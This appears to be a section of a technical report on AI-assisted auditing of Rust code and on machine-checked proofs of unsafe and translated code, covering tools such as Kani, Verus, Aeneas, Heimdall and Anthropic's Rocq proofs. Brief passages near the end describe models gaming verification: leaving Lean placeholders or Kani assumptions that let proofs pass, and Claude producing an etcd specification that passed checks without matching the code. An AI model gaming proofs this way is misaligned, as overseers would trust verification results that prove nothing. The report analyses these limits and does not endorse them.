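Anthropic's results also suggest that AI checks code better when people have written down the rules the code should obey. On 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, a model writing informal proofs rediscovered eight without those rules and all 21 with them. Safety contracts are rules of this kind, but the improvement might be smaller for unsafe code because logic bugs aren't memory bugs. A wrong rule might also mislead a model, as the one in Binder's comment misled people.

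### Sixty-three findings in Rust packages

*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), posted to the open-source security mailing list oss-security on 6 August, describes an AI-assisted search for flaws in Rust packages and larger programs that use them, including the Chromium browser and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Sergei G had sent maintainers 71 reports, and they had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Test programs reproduced the fault in the real code for 63 of the findings.

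The number 63 is easy to misread as a count of memory bugs. The post lists several kinds of fault, most of which are possible in entirely safe Rust:

| Kind of finding | What goes wrong | Memory bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Panic on untrusted input | The program stops | No |
| Algorithmic blow-up | A small input takes a huge amount of time or memory | No |
| Integer truncation that reaches unsafe code | Unsafe code uses a wrong number, such as a length | Yes, if the number leads to a bad access |
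| Unsound interface | Safe callers could cause undefined behaviour | Yes, in a program that makes the wrong calls |
| Logic bug | The program does the wrong thing, such as skipping a permission check | No |

Sergei G gives no totals for each kind. Truncation is a harmless-looking safe operation that can cause a memory bug. If a program converts the number 4,294,967,306 to a 32-bit integer with Rust's `as`, the result is 10, without an error. If the program then reserves ten bytes and an unsafe block copies the original number of bytes, the copy runs far past the end of the reserved memory. C has the same kind of conversion, so a translator could copy the mistake directly into Rust.

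Some of the most serious faults in Rust programs are not memory bugs. An audit of Rust replacements for the basic Unix commands, discussed by corrode, found many bugs where a program checks a file path and then uses it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker who can change the folder can replace part of the path with a link to another file. The program then acts on that file, possibly with an administrator's powers. Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` for this reason.

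*The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* describes another AI-assisted audit, which looked only for memory bugs because they are easy to verify. The auditor used GPT-5.5 and found no "truly devastating vulnerabilities", but was impressed enough to plan to use the model alongside fuzzers in future.

### How to compare the counts

Findings like these can make Rust look worse than it is, because the Rust and C communities count vulnerabilities differently. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, objects to comparing the two languages' CVE totals directly. Rust developers treat an unsound interface as a bug in the library, even if no program has ever called it in a harmful way. Nobody files a CVE against C's `strcpy`, only against a program that passes it a string that is too long. By C's standard, Bun's `PathString` and the old string-joining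 bug would probably not have counted as vulnerabilities.

By that standard, memory faults in Rust are rare, even though experts keep making them. In the searches of 2026, AI found faults in the standard library and the compiler that years of expert review had missed, which weakens the idea that only people can check unsafe code. People still had to sort the results. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is not a Rust expert, asked Rust developers to verify the five-line program before he filed it. According to the Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*, AI tools also produce plausible but worthless reports that take up hours of maintainers' time. The foundation has hired a full-time engineer to relieve them, partly by scanning important packages and checking the results first.

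However, sorting bug reports is much easier than approving unsafe code. Anyone can confirm a memory bug by running a program that triggers it, so Sergei G discarded or downgraded candidates that lacked such a program. But no single run can show that an unsafe block is sound, and the reviewers of Binder approved one whose safety comment was wrong.

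## Machine-checked proofs in place of human checking

A reviewer who approves an unsafe block has an argument that its safety contract holds. In Binder, that argument contained a false step that nobody noticed. A machine-checked proof is the same kind of argument, written precisely enough for a program to check every step. If AI models can write such proofs, people may not need to read the unsafe code at all. In 2026, several groups tried this on translations from C, Rust's standard library and compiled libraries.

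### A proof about one unsafe function

A proof about a function starts from a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees when it returns. For an unsafe function, the precondition includes the safety contract. A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program is about to test the loop's condition. This function writes one value into every element of an array:

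```rust
// precondition:  p is aligned and points to len integers in one live
//                allocation, which no other code uses during the call
// postcondition: each of those integers equals value
unsafe fn fill(p: *mut i32, len: usize, value: i32) {
    let mut i = 0;
    // invariant: i <= len, and the first i integers equal value
    while i < len {
        unsafe { *p.add(i) = value; }
        i += 1;
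    }
}
```

The proof has five steps:

1. Before the loop, `i` is 0. Zero is at most `len`, and there are no integers among "the first 0" that could have the wrong value, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. The loop condition ensures that `i` is less than `len`. By the precondition, `p.add(i)` is then the address of one of the array's integers, so the write is allowed.
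3. After the write, the first `i + 1` integers equal `value`. The program adds 1 to `i`, which was less than `len` and so is now at most `len`. The invariant holds again.
4. The loop stops when `i` is no longer less than `len`. Since the invariant limits `i` to at most `len`, the two are equal, and all `len` integers equal `value`.
5. The difference `len - i` shrinks by one on each pass, so the loop does stop.

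If the loop condition is `i <= len`, step 2 fails, because `i` may equal `len` and the write is then just past the end of the array. The Rust compiler accepts both versions.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, automates much of this. The programmer or model writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant beside the code, and Verus turns the steps into formulas for a solver, a program that tries to prove that they hold for all values. Verus accepts a file only when it has verified every function in it (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *VerusEval*). Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq, which RustBelt used) require more detailed proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. Both kinds of tool reject a wrong proof, whether a person or a model wrote it.

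The proof of `fill` assumes that the caller meets the precondition. A safe wrapper that takes a mutable slice can always meet it, but a C caller might not.

### Up to a bound, or for every input

Kani, an open-source tool from Amazon, requires less work from the programmer. It runs a harness that resembles a unit test but uses unknown values instead of specific ones. Kani copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and uses a solver to check whether any values lead to a fault. A harness for `fill` that allows arrays of up to eight integers would cover all possible contents of those arrays, but it would not cover longer arrays.

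Sometimes a bound on the number of loop iterations is enough for a full proof. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function from Amazon's virtual machine software that finds the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. Its loop never runs more than 93 times, so a bound of 94 covers every input. But the resulting formula was so large that the solver hadn't finished after an hour. When the researchers added a loop invariant, Kani no longer had to copy the loop, and the check took 0.54 seconds.

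They had wanted to prove that the result divides both inputs, but the solver couldn't prove this automatically, so the contract requires only that the result be greater than zero. A function that always returned 1 would satisfy it. Delmas and colleagues also warn that if a harness assumes something impossible, every proof succeeds because no inputs are left to check. Even without a contract, Kani checks for faults such as out-of-bounds accesses, but not for violations of Rust's rules on when references and raw pointers may overlap.

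Lean can be used to prove properties of safe Rust code. A tool called Charon extracts a simplified form of a Rust program from the compiler, and another, Aeneas, translates it into Lean functions. People or models can then prove theorems about these functions that hold for all inputs. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, Aeneas relies on the borrow checker's guarantees, and the company does not prove memory safety again. This makes the proofs much simpler, since the Lean functions don't need to describe memory, but the method mainly helps to show that safe code behaves correctly and does little for unsafe blocks. A borrow checker bug, like the one that lets the five-line program read freed memory, would also undermine the proofs.

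### A camera parser from the Linux kernel

Runtime Verification used machine-checked proofs on the kernel parser that it had fuzzed with the counting step left in. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes the whole process, in which language models helped at every step. The parser reads the description that a USB camera sends to the computer. It had two memory bugs of the same kind, reported in 2008 and 2024, and attackers had used the second to unlock phones.

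The team copied the C code out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust behind the same C interface, and ran both versions on 54,019 generated inputs, which exercised 93% of the jumps between pieces of code. One mismatch came from a mistake in the translation. Another came from the test harness, which left out the kernel's compiler setting that makes integer overflow wrap around. With both fixed, the versions agreed on every input. The team then put the 2024 bug back into both versions. On the same input, the C wrote outside its memory and the Rust panicked.

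Klaus's team set out to prove two properties of the parser in Lean. The first is that for every possible input, the parser returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, but never causes undefined behaviour. The team proved this, though Klaus acknowledges that much of it is true of any safe Rust code. The second is that the parser never panics on well-formed input. A panic inside the kernel can stop the whole machine. The team proved the central part of this second property, that the counting step never counts fewer items than the parser writes. Four smaller statements were still unproved in August.

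The team's original statement about the counting step was false, though it had seemed obviously true. An AI prover failed to prove it and found a counterexample in which a running total overflows. The team then corrected the statement by adding limits that valid input already satisfies.

In the company's earlier work on Binder, the Android driver with the mistaken safety comment, a union in the code blocked extraction into Lean. Threads would be another difficulty. Binder's vulnerability came from one thread interfering while another was partway through its work, and Aeneas leaves out such interference because it turns each Rust function into a mathematical function from inputs to outputs.

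The project also found a flaw in the original C. The parser computes a frame's size by multiplying its width, height and bits per pixel as 32-bit numbers. For a frame of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels at 32 bits each, the true product is 2^35, whose last 32 bits are all zero, so the computed size is zero. The code that copies frames uses the size of the allocated memory instead, so this isn't a memory bug. But a malformed description can stop the camera from working, and the consequences are worse on kernels that treat warnings as fatal.

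The Rust version had the same flaw, so the fuzzer reported no difference, and neither theorem mentions the frame size. The team found the flaw only when they stopped comparing the versions and looked at the frame size. Someone else had reported it ten days earlier, and Klaus's team later wrote three more patches.

### Heimdall: proving that two programs behave alike

The best results for proofs about AI translations come from eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record which files people open. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates these programs from C to Rust and tries to prove that each translation behaves like the original.

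In Heimdall, a model writes the Rust, and the compiler and the kernel's checker examine it. Rules then reject code that bypasses the safe functions of Aya, the Rust library for eBPF. Heimdall runs both compiled programs by symbolic execution, the method RustAssure applied to source functions, and uses a solver to search for any input on which they return different values, store different data or report different events. If the solver proves there is none, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise it supplies an example, and the model decides whether the translation or the C is wrong. Heimdall sends a wrong translation back for repair, but if the model finds the fault in the C, it stops so that a developer can look.

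With Claude Opus 4.6, Heimdall proved the translations of 109 of 115 programs equivalent to the originals, at an average of 18 minutes and about $3 each. It proved only some parts of three others, and the remaining three were too large for the solver. Dasu and colleagues also tested several models on 51 of the harder programs. The table shows how many translations the solver proved equivalent.

| Model | Coding agent alone | Heimdall as a fixed script | Coding agent following Heimdall's steps |
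|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 23 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 30 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 32 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | not run | 44 |

The agents working alone stopped when they believed their translations were equivalent. All of these translations compiled, but the kernel accepted between 71% and 96% of them, depending on the model. Some of the failures may be harmless, since over a quarter of equivalence failures across all runs came from keeping the same data in a different kind of storage. Even so, the gap shows that a successful build is weak evidence of correct behaviour, and that models do much better when a solver gives them exact counterexamples.

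eBPF has features that make this possible. The kernel refuses any program unless it can confirm that the program's memory accesses stay in bounds and that its loops end, so there are far fewer paths to explore than in an ordinary program. The programs are short, averaging between 40 and 526 lines in the collections that the researchers used. They keep lasting data in simple tables and reach the rest of the kernel through a limited set of functions, 56 of which Heimdall models. C and Rust versions also compile to the same bytecode, so the tool can compare them without reconciling the rules of two languages.

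Heimdall's translations still contain 15.5 unsafe operations on average, mostly ones that Aya requires. Nobody has to review these for most memory bugs, because the kernel checks the compiled program each time it loads. In effect, Heimdall proves equivalence and relies on the kernel's existing checker for memory safety. Ordinary programs have no such checker, so Heimdall's success rate doesn't indicate what would happen with Bun.

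Heimdall's proofs also assume that every call to the kernel succeeds and that unwritten memory contains zeros. Without these assumptions, the solver would report a difference wherever the Rust handled an error or cleared a buffer that the C didn't. Relaxing them is one way to find faults in the C. The tool found nine, and developers have fixed eight. In `filetop`, the C copied 4,096 bytes to record a file name that was usually much shorter, which exposed up to four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs. The kernel's checker had accepted the copy because it fitted inside the destination.

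An earlier system, VERT, also tried to prove AI translations equivalent to the original C. It compiles the C to WebAssembly, a portable low-level format, and mechanically converts the result into Rust, which is hard to read but should behave like the C. It then compares the model's Rust with this reference up to a bound. According to Dasu and colleagues, the method doesn't scale to programs with complex data structures. A bounded checker has to cover every possible arrangement of the pointers in such a structure, and the number of arrangements grows very quickly.

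### Proofs about 123 compiled libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, which did not involve translation into Rust. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The proofs cover the libraries' compiled machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.

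OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, explains that software converted the libraries' existing fuzzing harnesses into formal specifications, so nobody had to write them by hand. Each specification states that the harness never crashes on any input of up to 64 MB. Claude then wrote the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Rocq's kernel can check these proofs, which are too long for a person to review.

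Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before a proof could succeed. It found hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib decompression code follows its published standard, which is a stronger result than proving that it never crashes.

The proofs cover only what the harnesses and the model of the computer include. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for 239 entry points in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. The programs run in a single thread. The proofs don't cover inputs above a certain size or any part of a library that no harness calls. For example, a proof about giflib's old OSS-Fuzz harness would have missed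 the out-of-bounds write that Google's fuzzing found. Most phones and servers use processors other than RISC-V, for which the same source code compiles to different instructions.

In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program, including its built-in C library. AI models worked on the proof with expert guidance. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

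### How much of the standard library has proofs

Translated Rust also depends on the standard library. Since November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation have run a contest with cash rewards for proving that parts of the library are free of undefined behaviour. *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2025) reports that contestants had solved nine of the 27 challenges.

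Contributors working by hand wrote only 725 Kani harnesses in sixteen months, and the number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025. Amazon then built Autoharness, which generates a harness for each suitable function without a language model. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoharness generated 16,748 harnesses and Kani verified 11,970 of them. The library has about 34,000 functions, so the verified harnesses look like a third of the work.

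Most of the verified functions are safe ones, however. The table compares the Autoharness results with the researchers' approximate count of functions that involve unsafe code.

| Kind of function | In the library | Verified by Autoharness | Of these, with a written contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | about 7,500 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe functions with unsafe code inside | about 3,000 | 970 | 44 |
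| Other safe functions | about 23,500 | 10,194 | 67 |

Autoharness therefore covers about 11% of the unsafe functions. Contributors had also verified 694 contracts by hand, but even if each had covered another unsafe function, the share would be only about a fifth. Kani's proofs also do not cover data races or the rules on overlapping pointers. VeriFast, another tool in the contest, covers the pointer rules but takes more work. Contributors used it to prove 19 functions of the library's linked list sound for every caller.

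Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) reports that the contest found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, and presents this as a sign that the library's tests work well. The contest did find wrong safety comments and missing `unsafe` markers. A few months later, FORGE Lab reported the memory bugs it had found in the same library. Two of its three bug patterns involve code that a caller supplies. Such code usually enters the library through generic functions, which work with many types, and Autoharness had to skip over 9,600 of those. The contest probably found no new vulnerabilities partly because its tools could not check all the code, and partly because the library is good.

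### A proof of the wrong statement

When a model writes the specification as well as the proof, it can prove something that is true but of little use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had five models write Verus contracts for 762 tasks, which gave 13,716 results. They then checked whether each contract that Verus accepted ruled anything out, fit sample inputs and outputs, and was equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed everything without a warning. One contract was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection, so for a collection of [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

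The true share of good contracts is probably higher, because some warnings mean only that Verus failed to prove two contracts equivalent. But the sample inputs and outputs alone ruled out 23.6% of the accepted contracts. The researchers also examined 61 suspicious references and judged that 36 probably had defects.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write specifications from the descriptions of 581 programming-contest problems. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, while the other leading models got between 51% and 58%. Newer models would presumably do better. A model asked to judge the specifications missed 26% of the faulty ones that the researchers' tests caught. A second AI reviewer is therefore useful but not sufficient, as with Bun's `PathString`.

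Translation makes it especially likely that a specification will describe what the code does, bugs included, instead of what the requirements ask for. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs and found cases where a verifier would accept the fault. In over half of those cases, the model had made this mistake. A translator that derives its specification from the C code could likewise prove that the Rust reproduces a bug.

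These studies are about what a program should compute, which is harder to specify than memory safety. When a tool verifies a whole program, a mistake in an internal contract tends to make a proof fail. If a model forgets to require that `p` points to `len` integers, step 2 of the proof of `fill` fails. If it requires something that callers can't provide, the callers' proofs fail. A wrong contract can go undetected only where the tool checks just one side of it, as with a function that outside programs call or a description of what a C library does. A model could also leave a gap by using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof or adding an assumption in Kani, but a text search finds these.

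### Assumptions that no proof checks

Someone still has to check that a proof's assumptions are correct, and in translated programs the largest share of them concerns foreign code. A proof about the pipe in Bun would need to assume that libuv keeps the pipe's address and uses it on the next turn of the event loop. If it instead assumed that libuv was finished with the address when `close` returns, a tool could accept the original faulty code. The correct assumption has to come from libuv's documentation or source code, and nothing in the Rust code can confirm it.

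Concurrency is harder still, because a proof has to cover every order in which threads can act, including orders that arise when processors delay writes. According to the Rust Foundation, nobody has solved the contest's challenges on atomic types or on `Arc`, the pointer that lets threads share ownership. Whoever writes a proof must also choose one of the proposed versions of the borrowing rules, and the choice could turn out to be wrong.

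The tools can also have bugs. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have faults, and isn't much reassured to hear that a system has been verified. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) worry most about proofs where a model has rewritten the program in a mathematical language by itself. They describe researchers asking Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Mechanical translators like Charon and Aeneas avoid this problem, and proofs about machine code also avoid having to trust the compiler.

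### How much human checking is left

People don't always have to verify what the compiler can't. Claude's proofs cover machine code, which isn't divided into safe and unsafe parts, and no person had to argue that each memory access was valid. Heimdall does something similar for program behaviour. In both cases, people designed the framework once and then applied it to over a hundred programs.

The claim is still a fair description of most large translations. None of these projects verified the unsafe code in an AI translation of a large program, and they succeeded because of features that Bun lacks. Bun uses several threads, calls large C and C++ libraries and runs code that its users supply. A proof about Bun's Rust would depend most on assumptions at the boundary with C and C++, where most of the unsafe blocks are likely to stay. A proof about the whole compiled program would include the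 C libraries and remove many of those assumptions, but Bun is far larger than anything in these experiments, and it includes a JavaScript engine that writes new machine code as it runs.

For a smaller library, such a proof could replace the translation, since it would show that the original C has no memory bugs on the inputs the proof covers. But the proof applies to only one compiled program, so a model has to repair it after each change to the code or the compiler, and it may be hundreds of thousands of lines long. By contrast, Rust's compiler checks safe code again at every build.
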